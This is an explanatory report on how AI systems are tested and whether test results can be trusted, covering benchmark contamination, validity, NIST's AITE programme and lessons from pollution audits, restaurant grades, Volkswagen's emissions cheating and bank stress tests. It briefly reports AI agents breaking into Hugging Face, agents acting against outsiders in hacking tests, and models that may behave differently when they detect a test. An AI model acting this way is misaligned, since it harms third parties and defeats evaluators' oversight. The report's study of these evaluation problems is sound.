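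Secret test results can influence developers if the government can act on them. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, a Commerce Department directive in June 2026 led to the worldwide suspension of two Anthropic models within 90 minutes. The department lifted its restrictions on 30 June. A developer that has seen this has good reason to fear a bad result, even a secret one. But outsiders can't tell whether such an order is based on test results or on a dispute with the company, and the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic.

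Secrecy can also make the tests less effective. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry worries that companies officials haven't briefed may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Outside researchers can't suggest improvements to tests they haven't seen. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research groups published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy points out that the people working to prevent another such attack can't find out whether the government's framework tests for this kind of behaviour.

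A test does nothing for transparency if its existence, method and result are all secret. Even partial disclosure would help. If a government published only a list of the models it had tested, the public would at least know that the tests took place (the second row of the table rather than the third).

When test results are withheld, public trust has to rest on the tester's reputation. A tester can earn that reputation over time by publishing work that outsiders can check, as UK AISI can with its public forecasts. Outsiders can't tell whether a tester that keeps its results secret is just as accurate. CAISI can draw on NIST's long record in other fields, but losing two directors in about four months is unlikely to have reassured people about its independence.

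Officials may still try to get public credit for secret tests. Semafor reports that officials told AI companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework. An announcement that a model had "completed government review" would be performative if the audience could not know what the review involved or whether the model could have failed.

### Whether secrecy has reduced trust

More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to release the framework, according to Semafor. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories predicted that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust. That is plausible, but they had no measurements to support it. In CBS News polling, nearly two thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. People could have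 many reasons for that view, and most have probably never heard of the framework. The very high support for publishing safety tests in Verasight's poll shows that people want disclosure, but it doesn't show how they react to secrecy.

Experiments on government transparency give reason to doubt that publishing test results would raise trust. In experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea, published in 2013, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues found that transparency had a small and sometimes negative effect on trust in government. British participants in Wuttke and colleagues' study also lost trust when they read about the problems with government AI.

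But these experiments compared people who had more information with people who had less, and those with less didn't necessarily know that the government was hiding anything. Someone who learns that officials tested a model and refused to release the results may react differently from someone who never hears of the test. To measure this, researchers could tell one group that the government had tested a model and published the results, tell another that it had tested the model but kept the results secret, and not mention a test to a third. They should ask separately about trust in the model and in the tester, because secrecy might damage only trust in the tester.

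## Studies of whether test scores predict behaviour in use

A published test result helps people only if it predicts how the system behaves in use. British police have seen face recognition do much worse on a force's own cameras than on test footage. Most people who design tests for language models don't check for gaps like this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 31% came with a comparison to a more realistic setting.

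### Systems that have seen the questions

Contamination means that a system has trained on a test's questions or answers, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for about 18 months to promote new models. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives the report and the code, and passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden checks. But the fixes that human programmers wrote are on public websites where AI companies collect training data.

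OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each model could reproduce some of the human fixes or problem descriptions. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID number. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest cases by hand. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, but it published an equally embarrassing example from its own model.

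OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 problems that an older model had failed to solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some hidden checks required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned. That percentage applies only to the hard problems OpenAI selected, but it means about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems were nearly impossible to solve fairly. A very good programmer with no inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

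GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the checks required a setting that the problem didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI didn't measure how much of that rise came from memory, but it concluded that further gains in the score no longer showed real improvement.

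In CAISI's tests two months later, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by much more on PortBench, a programming test that isn't public, than on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination might explain some of the difference, but the two tests also use different kinds of task, so the result is only weak evidence of contamination.

Keeping test questions secret prevents direct contamination, but Bean and colleagues describe a slower kind that can happen without any developer seeing the questions. When everyone in a field tries to raise the same score, they keep the training methods that happen to suit that test and drop the others.

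### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence of what it is meant to measure. This is easy to judge for a typing test but much harder for a test of "reasoning" or "safety".

Bean and colleagues searched more than 46,000 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used error margins or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

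One example is AIME, an American school mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle awkward numbers. CAISI used a mock version of this exam to compare DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models. The results are reasonable evidence about competition mathematics but weaker evidence about a payroll calculation.

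The review covers academic papers up to 2024, so it leaves out most tests built by companies and governments. When two experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately well. The review's figures show how rarely anyone checks validity, but they can't establish how many benchmarks are bad, because a benchmark may predict behaviour well even if its paper never discusses validity.

A newer study shows that a test can give very steady results and still leave its meaning in doubt. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model that prefers a sure 8 is cautious. The researchers varied the wording in dozens of ways, changed the order of the options, and asked for answers in different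 formats. The switching points of three recent models, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, hardly moved. The switching point of Anthropic's Opus 5 moved by as much as 1.5 tokens, depending on how the choices were presented. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures show the opposite.)

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they work out the average value of each lottery and pick the higher one. If so, the test may measure arithmetic as much as attitude to risk. A model that calculates correctly in a token game might still delete a customer's files to finish a job faster. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that answers about lotteries may not predict what models do when they act on their own.

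### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks ask each question in one wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded the questions in six well-known benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and correctly answered at least one rewording of 64% of those it had originally got wrong. Because the changes went both ways, rewording did not consistently raise or lower models' overall scores. The changes matter more to a person who asks a single question in a single wording.

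The effect of wording, which ordinary scores do not show, also varied by benchmark. The result for the original wording differed from the result for most other wordings on 3.4% of questions in GSM8K and 15.3% in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and in every family there was a question they could get right within four attempts. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between best-case and consistent performance ranged from 8 to 80 percentage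 points.

Simple arithmetic explains some of this fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The same calculation applies to the welfare office's software, which read 97.4% of documents correctly. If its errors also fell at random, 27% of claimants who sent in a dozen documents would have at least one misread, which an office manager who saw only the 97.4% might not expect.

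The exam probably makes models look worse than they are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model had failed, and preferred failures that would look absurd. It is better evidence of the difference between a model's best and usual performance than of how often models fail. Questions about what is in a picture accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on these questions than on text.

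The software around a model, which testers call a harness, can matter even more than the wording. It controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the organiser's standard harness. With OpenAI's own harness, the model scored 99.9%, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The score with the standard harness is better for comparing models, since all of them can use it, but the score with OpenAI's harness may better show what OpenAI's customers can do, though only if they get that harness too.

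### From a model's score to a person's success

Government testers worry that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models have outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but a written test doesn't show whether a beginner with a chatbot can do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the companies' safety filters turned off. The researchers chose these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks.

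Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial found no sign of a large benefit from AI. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this difference could be due to chance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

The models may still have helped. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable benefit).

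The participants' chat records show possible reasons why AI helped them less than expected from the benchmark scores. Experts write the benchmark questions and know the right terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences, and participants with AI ordered the right materials no more often than those without it. Two fifths of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

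The models in the trial are far behind those of late 2026, so its result isn't a reliable guide to the present danger. Its design is more useful than its result, but far too slow for a review of at most 30 days like the American one. The participants finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Governments could still run such a trial every year or so and record the same models' benchmark scores, which would give testers some idea of what a given score means for a person at a laboratory bench.

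### What a clean test says about rare failures

A system may pass every trial in a test and still fail often enough to hurt many people. Suppose it fails at a true rate of p, and each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

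p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a run with no failures would be below 5%.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

A system that passes 3,000 trials without a failure could still fail up to a million times in a billion uses. The table gives upper limits, not estimates, so the true number might be zero. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 million.

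Tests with few runs can also miss fairly common problems. In UK AISI's hacking test of July 2026, agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, a team that watched only 30 runs would have about an 8% chance of seeing no such case.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the welfare office's software had passed 3,000 trials on typed pages, the limit of 0.1% would apply only to typed pages. It doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers keep searching for a message that works rather than sending messages at random. Searching for weaknesses, as UK AISI does, therefore tests safeguards much more efficiently than asking millions of random questions. For ordinary accidents, real use is the cheapest source of large numbers of trials, provided somebody records the failures and shares them with the tester.

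### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, NIST began the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that deals with several of these problems. A NIST division that tests technology runs it, separately from CAISI's work on national security. NIST (2026) says the programme will keep its test data sequestered and apply the same data, measures and scoring to every model.

Organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider supplies a dataset that others can't get and a useful task to perform on it, and NIST measures how well leading models perform it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. The first three tasks all require models to interpret images, and NIST's *AITE Overview* lists how NIST scores them.

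| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots (tiny devices that can hold single electrons) | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost, which weighs missed events against false alarms |

Sequestered data should prevent most direct contamination, as it has in NIST's face recognition tests. Using the same set-up for every system prevents disputes like the one over GPT-6 Astra's two scores. NIST posts the results of every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it, so developers can't publish only their best results. The leaderboard will also show margins of uncertainty, which most of the academic benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review lacked.

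Data providers could also help with construct validity. The welfare office could supply its own photographs of handwritten letters and ask NIST to test which models copy the figures correctly. The score would predict the office's error rate much better than any general test of reading. But the office might wait years. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but it will accept very few new ones in the first phase and will choose them partly by how easy they are to add.

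Until then, the results will apply to very little beyond the three tasks. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page tells readers not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks.

The tests are also too small to rule out rare errors. A model with no errors in the 10,000 genome trials could still have an error rate of 0.03%, or about one variant in 3,300. If 300 of the 3,000 images in the public safety test show an emergency, a model that recognises all of them could still miss up to 1% of emergencies in use.

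Entry is voluntary, so a model's absence will be as hard to interpret as a missing label. The programme began with results for one example model, an open model from autumn 2025. Most of the face recognition industry took part in NIST's tests, but developers of general models can choose from many other leaderboards.

Closed models also make it harder to keep test questions secret. NIST's face recognition photographs stay secret because NIST runs the software itself. If it sent AITE's questions to a model on a company's servers, the company could record them, and NIST would have to rely on the company's promise to keep them secret.

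Developers can also learn from repeated entries. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a model that are all truly 90% accurate on a test with 3,000 questions. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about one percentage point too high by luck. That can change the order of a close ranking unless NIST limits the number of entries or shows them all.

AITE doesn't cover dangerous abilities or safeguards, and it doesn't track models once they are in use. Finding out whether its scores predict behaviour in use would require counting errors in the laboratories and emergency services that adopt a tested model.

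### What testers can conclude with different access

Testers who can only send a model questions and read its answers can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but they have much more trouble showing that a failure doesn't exist, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible questions. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that serious auditors also need to see the model's internal workings and the company's documents.

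A tester with access to a model's internal workings can calculate which small changes to a question push the model towards a forbidden answer, which is far quicker than guessing. The tester can also retrain the model briefly. If a dangerous skill appears after an hour of training, the model probably had most of it already and had only been trained to refuse. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because their users can do the same.

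A tester with a company's training data could search it for the test questions. Without that data, OpenAI had to look for contamination by getting other companies' models to recite answers. A company's records of its own tests show which weaknesses it already knows about. Usage records show what people ask, so a tester can give common requests more weight. They may also contain the rare failures that a few thousand trials will miss.

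Testers get different kinds of access from different developers. CAISI can examine all the internal values of a DeepSeek model it has downloaded, but DeepSeek doesn't give it the training data. Anthropic and OpenAI have given government testers some internal records, such as the scores of their safety filters. A tester's conclusions should therefore depend on the access it had as well as its results. "We found no way past the safeguards" is a much stronger statement from a team that had the filter scores for two months than from one that had an ordinary account for a week.

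A company that gives outsiders deeper access to its model risks having it stolen, and in 2026 researchers were still working on secure ways to provide that access. Even full access doesn't guarantee a full explanation, because what happens inside a model is hard to interpret. Documents are also becoming less straightforward, because companies increasingly use AI systems to supervise and evaluate other AI systems, and their own staff may struggle to verify those judgements.

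Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, much as some diesel cars polluted less when their software detected an emissions test.

### What a test report must contain

NIST is also working on guidance for organisations that want to design their own tests. In August 2026 it published a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), and asked for comments by 6 October. The draft describes a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own goals (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The organisation decides what it wants to know, then combines several exercises and tools that produce data on it.

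This approach and AITE have opposite strengths. A hospital that designs its own test can measure what matters on its own wards, but its results are hard to compare with another hospital's. The hospital would also do the testing itself, rather than a public body, so the draft could improve tests without making them more independent.

NIST specifically invited comments from people who use evaluation reports, such as managers and buyers. That is sensible, because they can judge a score only if the report gives them enough information. A separate NIST draft lists what public documentation about models and datasets should or could include.

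Readers of a test report need to know how many items the laboratory tested. The statement "The software scored 91% on handwriting in a government test" doesn't give the welfare office that number. If the laboratory used 1,000 photographs, the true figure probably lies between 89% and 93%. If it used 100, the range is 84% to 95%, which means anywhere from about 100 to 320 misread photographs a month. The office can't decide how many clerks to hire without knowing how many photographs the laboratory used.

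The report should also give the exact version of the software and its settings, because the vendor may have changed both since the test. It should say where the photographs came from, how the laboratory chose them, and whether the vendor could have seen them. It should also say what counts as an error, since a missing comma in an address matters less than a missing zero in a rent payment. Repeated runs on the same page would show whether the software's answers change from day to day.

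For a frontier model, readers also need to know how long the testers had, which safeguards were on, what harness and computing budget they used, and what access the developer refused. UK AISI did well by this standard in its report on Zero Energy, where it disclosed even its own setup error.

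## Field studies of testing in other industries

No study seems to have measured whether a government test of AI helped the people it was meant to protect. Researchers have tried to measure this for factories, restaurants, cars and banks, where official tests have a longer history and harm is easier to count.

### Who pays the tester: factories in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of the more polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to get an outside audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, a private firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, can't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for a false report.

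Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared the auditors' readings with a second set that other testers took at the same factories without warning. For particles in smoke, the auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but the second readings showed 59% were over it. The auditors must therefore have passed at least 52 of every 59 factories over the limit, or 88%. This is close to the 90% of bad systems that pass the lax test in the earlier worked example. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the second readings.

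The audits were also suspiciously cheap. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably didn't take all the samples. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and barely looked at them.

For two years, the regulator let the researchers change the audit system for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

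Under the old system, the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant was 29 percentage points higher than the share in the second measurements. Under the new system, the gap was about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from picking more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the second measurements.

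Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which were also the most likely to be penalised. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed factories' behaviour mainly where a penalty was likely.

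The trial can't show which change mattered most, because it was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

A public fund could pay for AI audits in the same way, and a second laboratory could repeat a fifth of the tests. CAISI and UK AISI already get their money from taxpayers, but they need developers' permission to test unreleased models, and the Gujarat trial didn't test the effects of that kind of dependence. The trial also isn't evidence that government staff make better testers. The auditors were private firms under both systems, and a court had introduced the audits because government inspections seemed to be failing.

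Repeat measurements of AI systems would be harder to interpret. The auditors and the colleges used the same standard procedures, so a large and consistent gap between their results was evidence of false reporting. In AI testing, changing the harness alone can produce a large gap, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same puzzle games. Until laboratories agree on methods, a bonus for matching a second laboratory's results might reward them more for copying its set-up than for reporting honestly.

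### Publication: restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Two months later, the county started giving every restaurant it inspected a grade card for its window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, and a score in the 80s earned a B. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card.

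Restaurant hygiene grade cards help show the effect of publishing test results, because the government was already inspecting restaurants and the main change was publication. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* found that customers responded to the cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its inspection score. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade restaurants, and lowered it by about 1% at C-grade restaurants. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, after allowing for two changes in the scoring rules.

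Higher hygiene scores could reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions and estimated that restaurant grade cards had cut admissions for food-related illness by 20%. Their finding became one of the most cited successes of public disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades afterwards. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reported that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates they identified.

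Ho and colleagues had accepted the Los Angeles finding, and planned to use hospital admissions to measure the effect of a grading system they had designed for the Seattle area. They found that admissions vary too much from year to year to detect even a 20% fall, so they re-examined the Los Angeles data to see why the effect had been so clear there. Records covering a longer period showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before grading began. The main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Egg producers introduced testing and vaccination, and illness fell across the region, including in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants.

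| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

The two studies reach different results mainly because they compare Los Angeles with different places. Both subtract the change elsewhere from the change in Los Angeles and attribute the difference to the cards. Jin and Leslie used the rest of California for comparison, including the north, which had escaped the outbreak, so the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of grading. Their data also started in 1995, after the outbreak had peaked. Ho and colleagues applied the same model to the other southern counties and found the same apparent effect, even though grading rules hadn't changed there.

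They also disagree about the model. Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison and assumed that, outside Los Angeles, these followed the same trend as food-related illnesses. But admissions for food-related illnesses were falling while those for other digestive illnesses were rising. When Ho and colleagues allowed for separate trends and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared.

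In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) pointed out that admissions still fell much more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and that illness had been falling there since 1994. They also argued that a spillover should be later and weaker than the effect in Los Angeles, but the drop in the other counties was just as large and early. The reanalysis is more convincing, and Jin and Leslie have accepted that the results with separate trends are more trustworthy.

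The cards may still have affected illness. Los Angeles averaged only 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, and *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, an earlier version of the reanalysis by Ho and colleagues, says that study designs which avoid false alarms can't detect even a substantial effect.

Without the illness finding, it is again unclear why inspection scores rose. The Transparency Policy Project cites some evidence that Los Angeles inspectors have become more lenient over time, and research that found grade inflation in San Diego. There is stronger evidence that customers responded to the scores, including a later study in San Francisco. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with others. A prominent warning reduced it by a further 9%.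 Restaurants that got a warning were less likely to get another, though this too depends on inspectors' scores.

AI developers' scores could also rise after publication because the models improved, because developers trained them for the test, or because the tester became more lenient. To tell these apart, researchers need to count failures outside the test, such as hijacked accounts or benefit claims that software gets wrong. The law required California doctors and laboratories to report salmonella cases, and those records exposed the problem with the original finding. No record of AI failures is nearly as complete.

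A kitchen is also much easier to grade than a general-purpose model, because almost every diner wants the same thing. Leslie made a similar point about health insurers in an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). One customer wants the cheapest plan and another wants the best care, so a single grade would mean different things to each. Insurers might also improve their grade at the expense of what it left out, as the multitask model predicts. The same language model may give tax advice and write hospital software, so a letter grade makes more sense for one defined use, such as reading claimants' documents.

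### Gaming: Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators in the United States and Europe used to approve diesel cars based on laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked for signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that never turned, and ran the pollution controls fully only when it detected one. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe.

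Outsiders found this by testing the cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid West Virginia University about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) to test diesel cars on American roads. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on various routes in California. They also drove one nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

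WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that in road tests, one Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the American limit and another's were 5 to 20 times the limit. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* adds that both Volkswagens met the limit when tested in California's official laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was not tested there but mostly met the limit on the road, so a good car could pass the road test.

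The US Environmental Protection Agency tested only a few dozen cars a year, and neither its tests nor manufacturers' checks on cars in use had found the problem. The university's measurements revealed the difference between emissions in the laboratory and on the road, but couldn't explain it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted to the software in September 2015, 16 months after the university's report, under pressure from American regulators who were refusing to approve its new diesels.

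European regulators performed worse. Transport & Environment (2016), a campaign group, argues that none of them had checked cars outside the narrow approval test or enforced the ban on cheating software that had been law since 2007. However, work on a road test had begun before the scandal. ICCT (2014) published road measurements for 15 diesel cars, and all but one of the organisations that supplied the European data were already involved in the European Commission's work on the new rules.

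The scandal sped up that work. A briefing by the European Court of Auditors describes the changes, which include a new laboratory test, a road test for nitrogen oxides and checks on cars already in use. Interested outsiders can now run emissions tests too.

The new system has weaknesses. According to Agence Europe's *EU post-Dieselgate legislation is an improvement, not a panacea*, the Commission set a temporary road limit of 168 milligrams per kilometre, up from the 128 initially proposed, so a car could pass while emitting more than twice the laboratory limit of 80. More than ten million cars had been recalled by 2019, but the limited data available suggested that the recalls had done little to reduce pollution. The auditors also warned that manufacturers might tune their cars to the new test and that high costs might limit independent testing (EU Reporter, 2019).

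Deliberate cheating only partly explains why diesel vehicles emit more on the road than in laboratory tests. The Stockholm Environment Institute describes a study that linked excess diesel emissions to 38,000 premature deaths worldwide in 2015. It notes that engine settings, broken parts and poor maintenance also contribute to the excess. A narrow test can therefore mislead people even when the manufacturer is honest.

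This is an argument for testing AI systems in conditions they can't distinguish from real use, and for continuing to test them after release. Keeping the questions secret isn't enough, because a system may only need to detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did. A language model might, for example, detect that a company network has no real users and behave differently, even if nobody programmed it to. Developers who run a model on their own servers can also see which account is sending the questions. Testers could avoid this by repeating some of their tests from ordinary accounts that the developer can't link to them.

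The West Virginia researchers could borrow or rent a car that was one or two years old and know that it was essentially what regulators had approved. AI testers often can't do the equivalent, because developers can update an online model the day after a test, and outsiders may then have no access to the old version. If the model behaves worse than the test suggested, they can't tell whether the test was misleading or the model has changed. Developers could prevent this by keeping each tested version available to researchers for a year or so. The West Virginia researchers also had a legal limit to compare their results with, and an instrument that measured the same gas in the laboratory and on the road. People who test AI systems for manipulation have no agreed unit for measuring it and no agreed safe level.

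### Confidence: the bank stress tests

In early 2009, investors feared that some of America's largest banks would collapse, but couldn't tell which. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors estimated how much each of the 19 largest would lose in a deep two-year recession. In May they published the results for each bank, broken down by type of loan. Ten banks needed more capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs losses. The Treasury had already promised to provide any capital they couldn't raise privately. Only one of the ten, the car-loan company GMAC, needed more government money.

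European supervisors held similar tests in the next two years and found much less wrong.

| Test | Banks tested | Banks short of capital | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion |
| Europe, July 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion |
| Europe, July 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion |

Most European banks passed the EU's stress tests, but some of those that passed were in serious trouble within months. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed in July 2010. Four months later, Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably in July 2011 and needed rescuing in October.

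The European tests were lenient on the risk that worried investors most, which was losses on government bonds. In 2010, supervisors counted those losses only if a bank held the bonds for trading, which left out most of the bonds. The tests also measured capital, while Dexia's immediate problem was that other institutions had stopped lending to it. Its result was accurate about the danger of a capital shortfall but nearly useless for judging whether the bank could keep borrowing.

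Share prices give some idea of how investors reacted to bank stress tests. In *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* (2015), Candelon and Sy found that the 2009 American test significantly raised the share prices of the banks it covered. The 2011 European test was the only one they studied with a significant negative effect. They suggest that how supervisors governed the European test mattered more than technical choices, such as the severity of the imagined recession.

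*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had already worked out which American banks would fall short of capital. The size of the shortfalls surprised them, and banks with larger shortfalls than expected lost value. The test therefore raised confidence in the banks as a group while lowering it in the weakest ones, which is roughly what calibrated trust requires.

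A lenient test can still be useful if detailed results are published. In their 2011 stress test, European supervisors released around 3,000 figures for each bank, compared with about 150 the year before. *Supervisors as Information Producers* (Petrella and Resti, 2013) found that investors used this information, including the estimates of how badly each bank would do in a downturn. Analysts who thought the official assumptions too gentle could apply harsher ones to the same figures. But the detail didn't reassure the market, and reassurance probably wasn't warranted in the circumstances.

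The American test was also backed by public money. Supervisors could risk reporting bad news because the Treasury had said how it would deal with it. In Europe, a frank result might have started a panic, and there was no common fund to stop it. For example, the European test in July 2010 found no shortfall at any Irish bank. In March 2011, once Ireland had rescue loans to draw on, its central bank tested four banks with the help of an outside firm, BlackRock, and found that they needed €24 billion.

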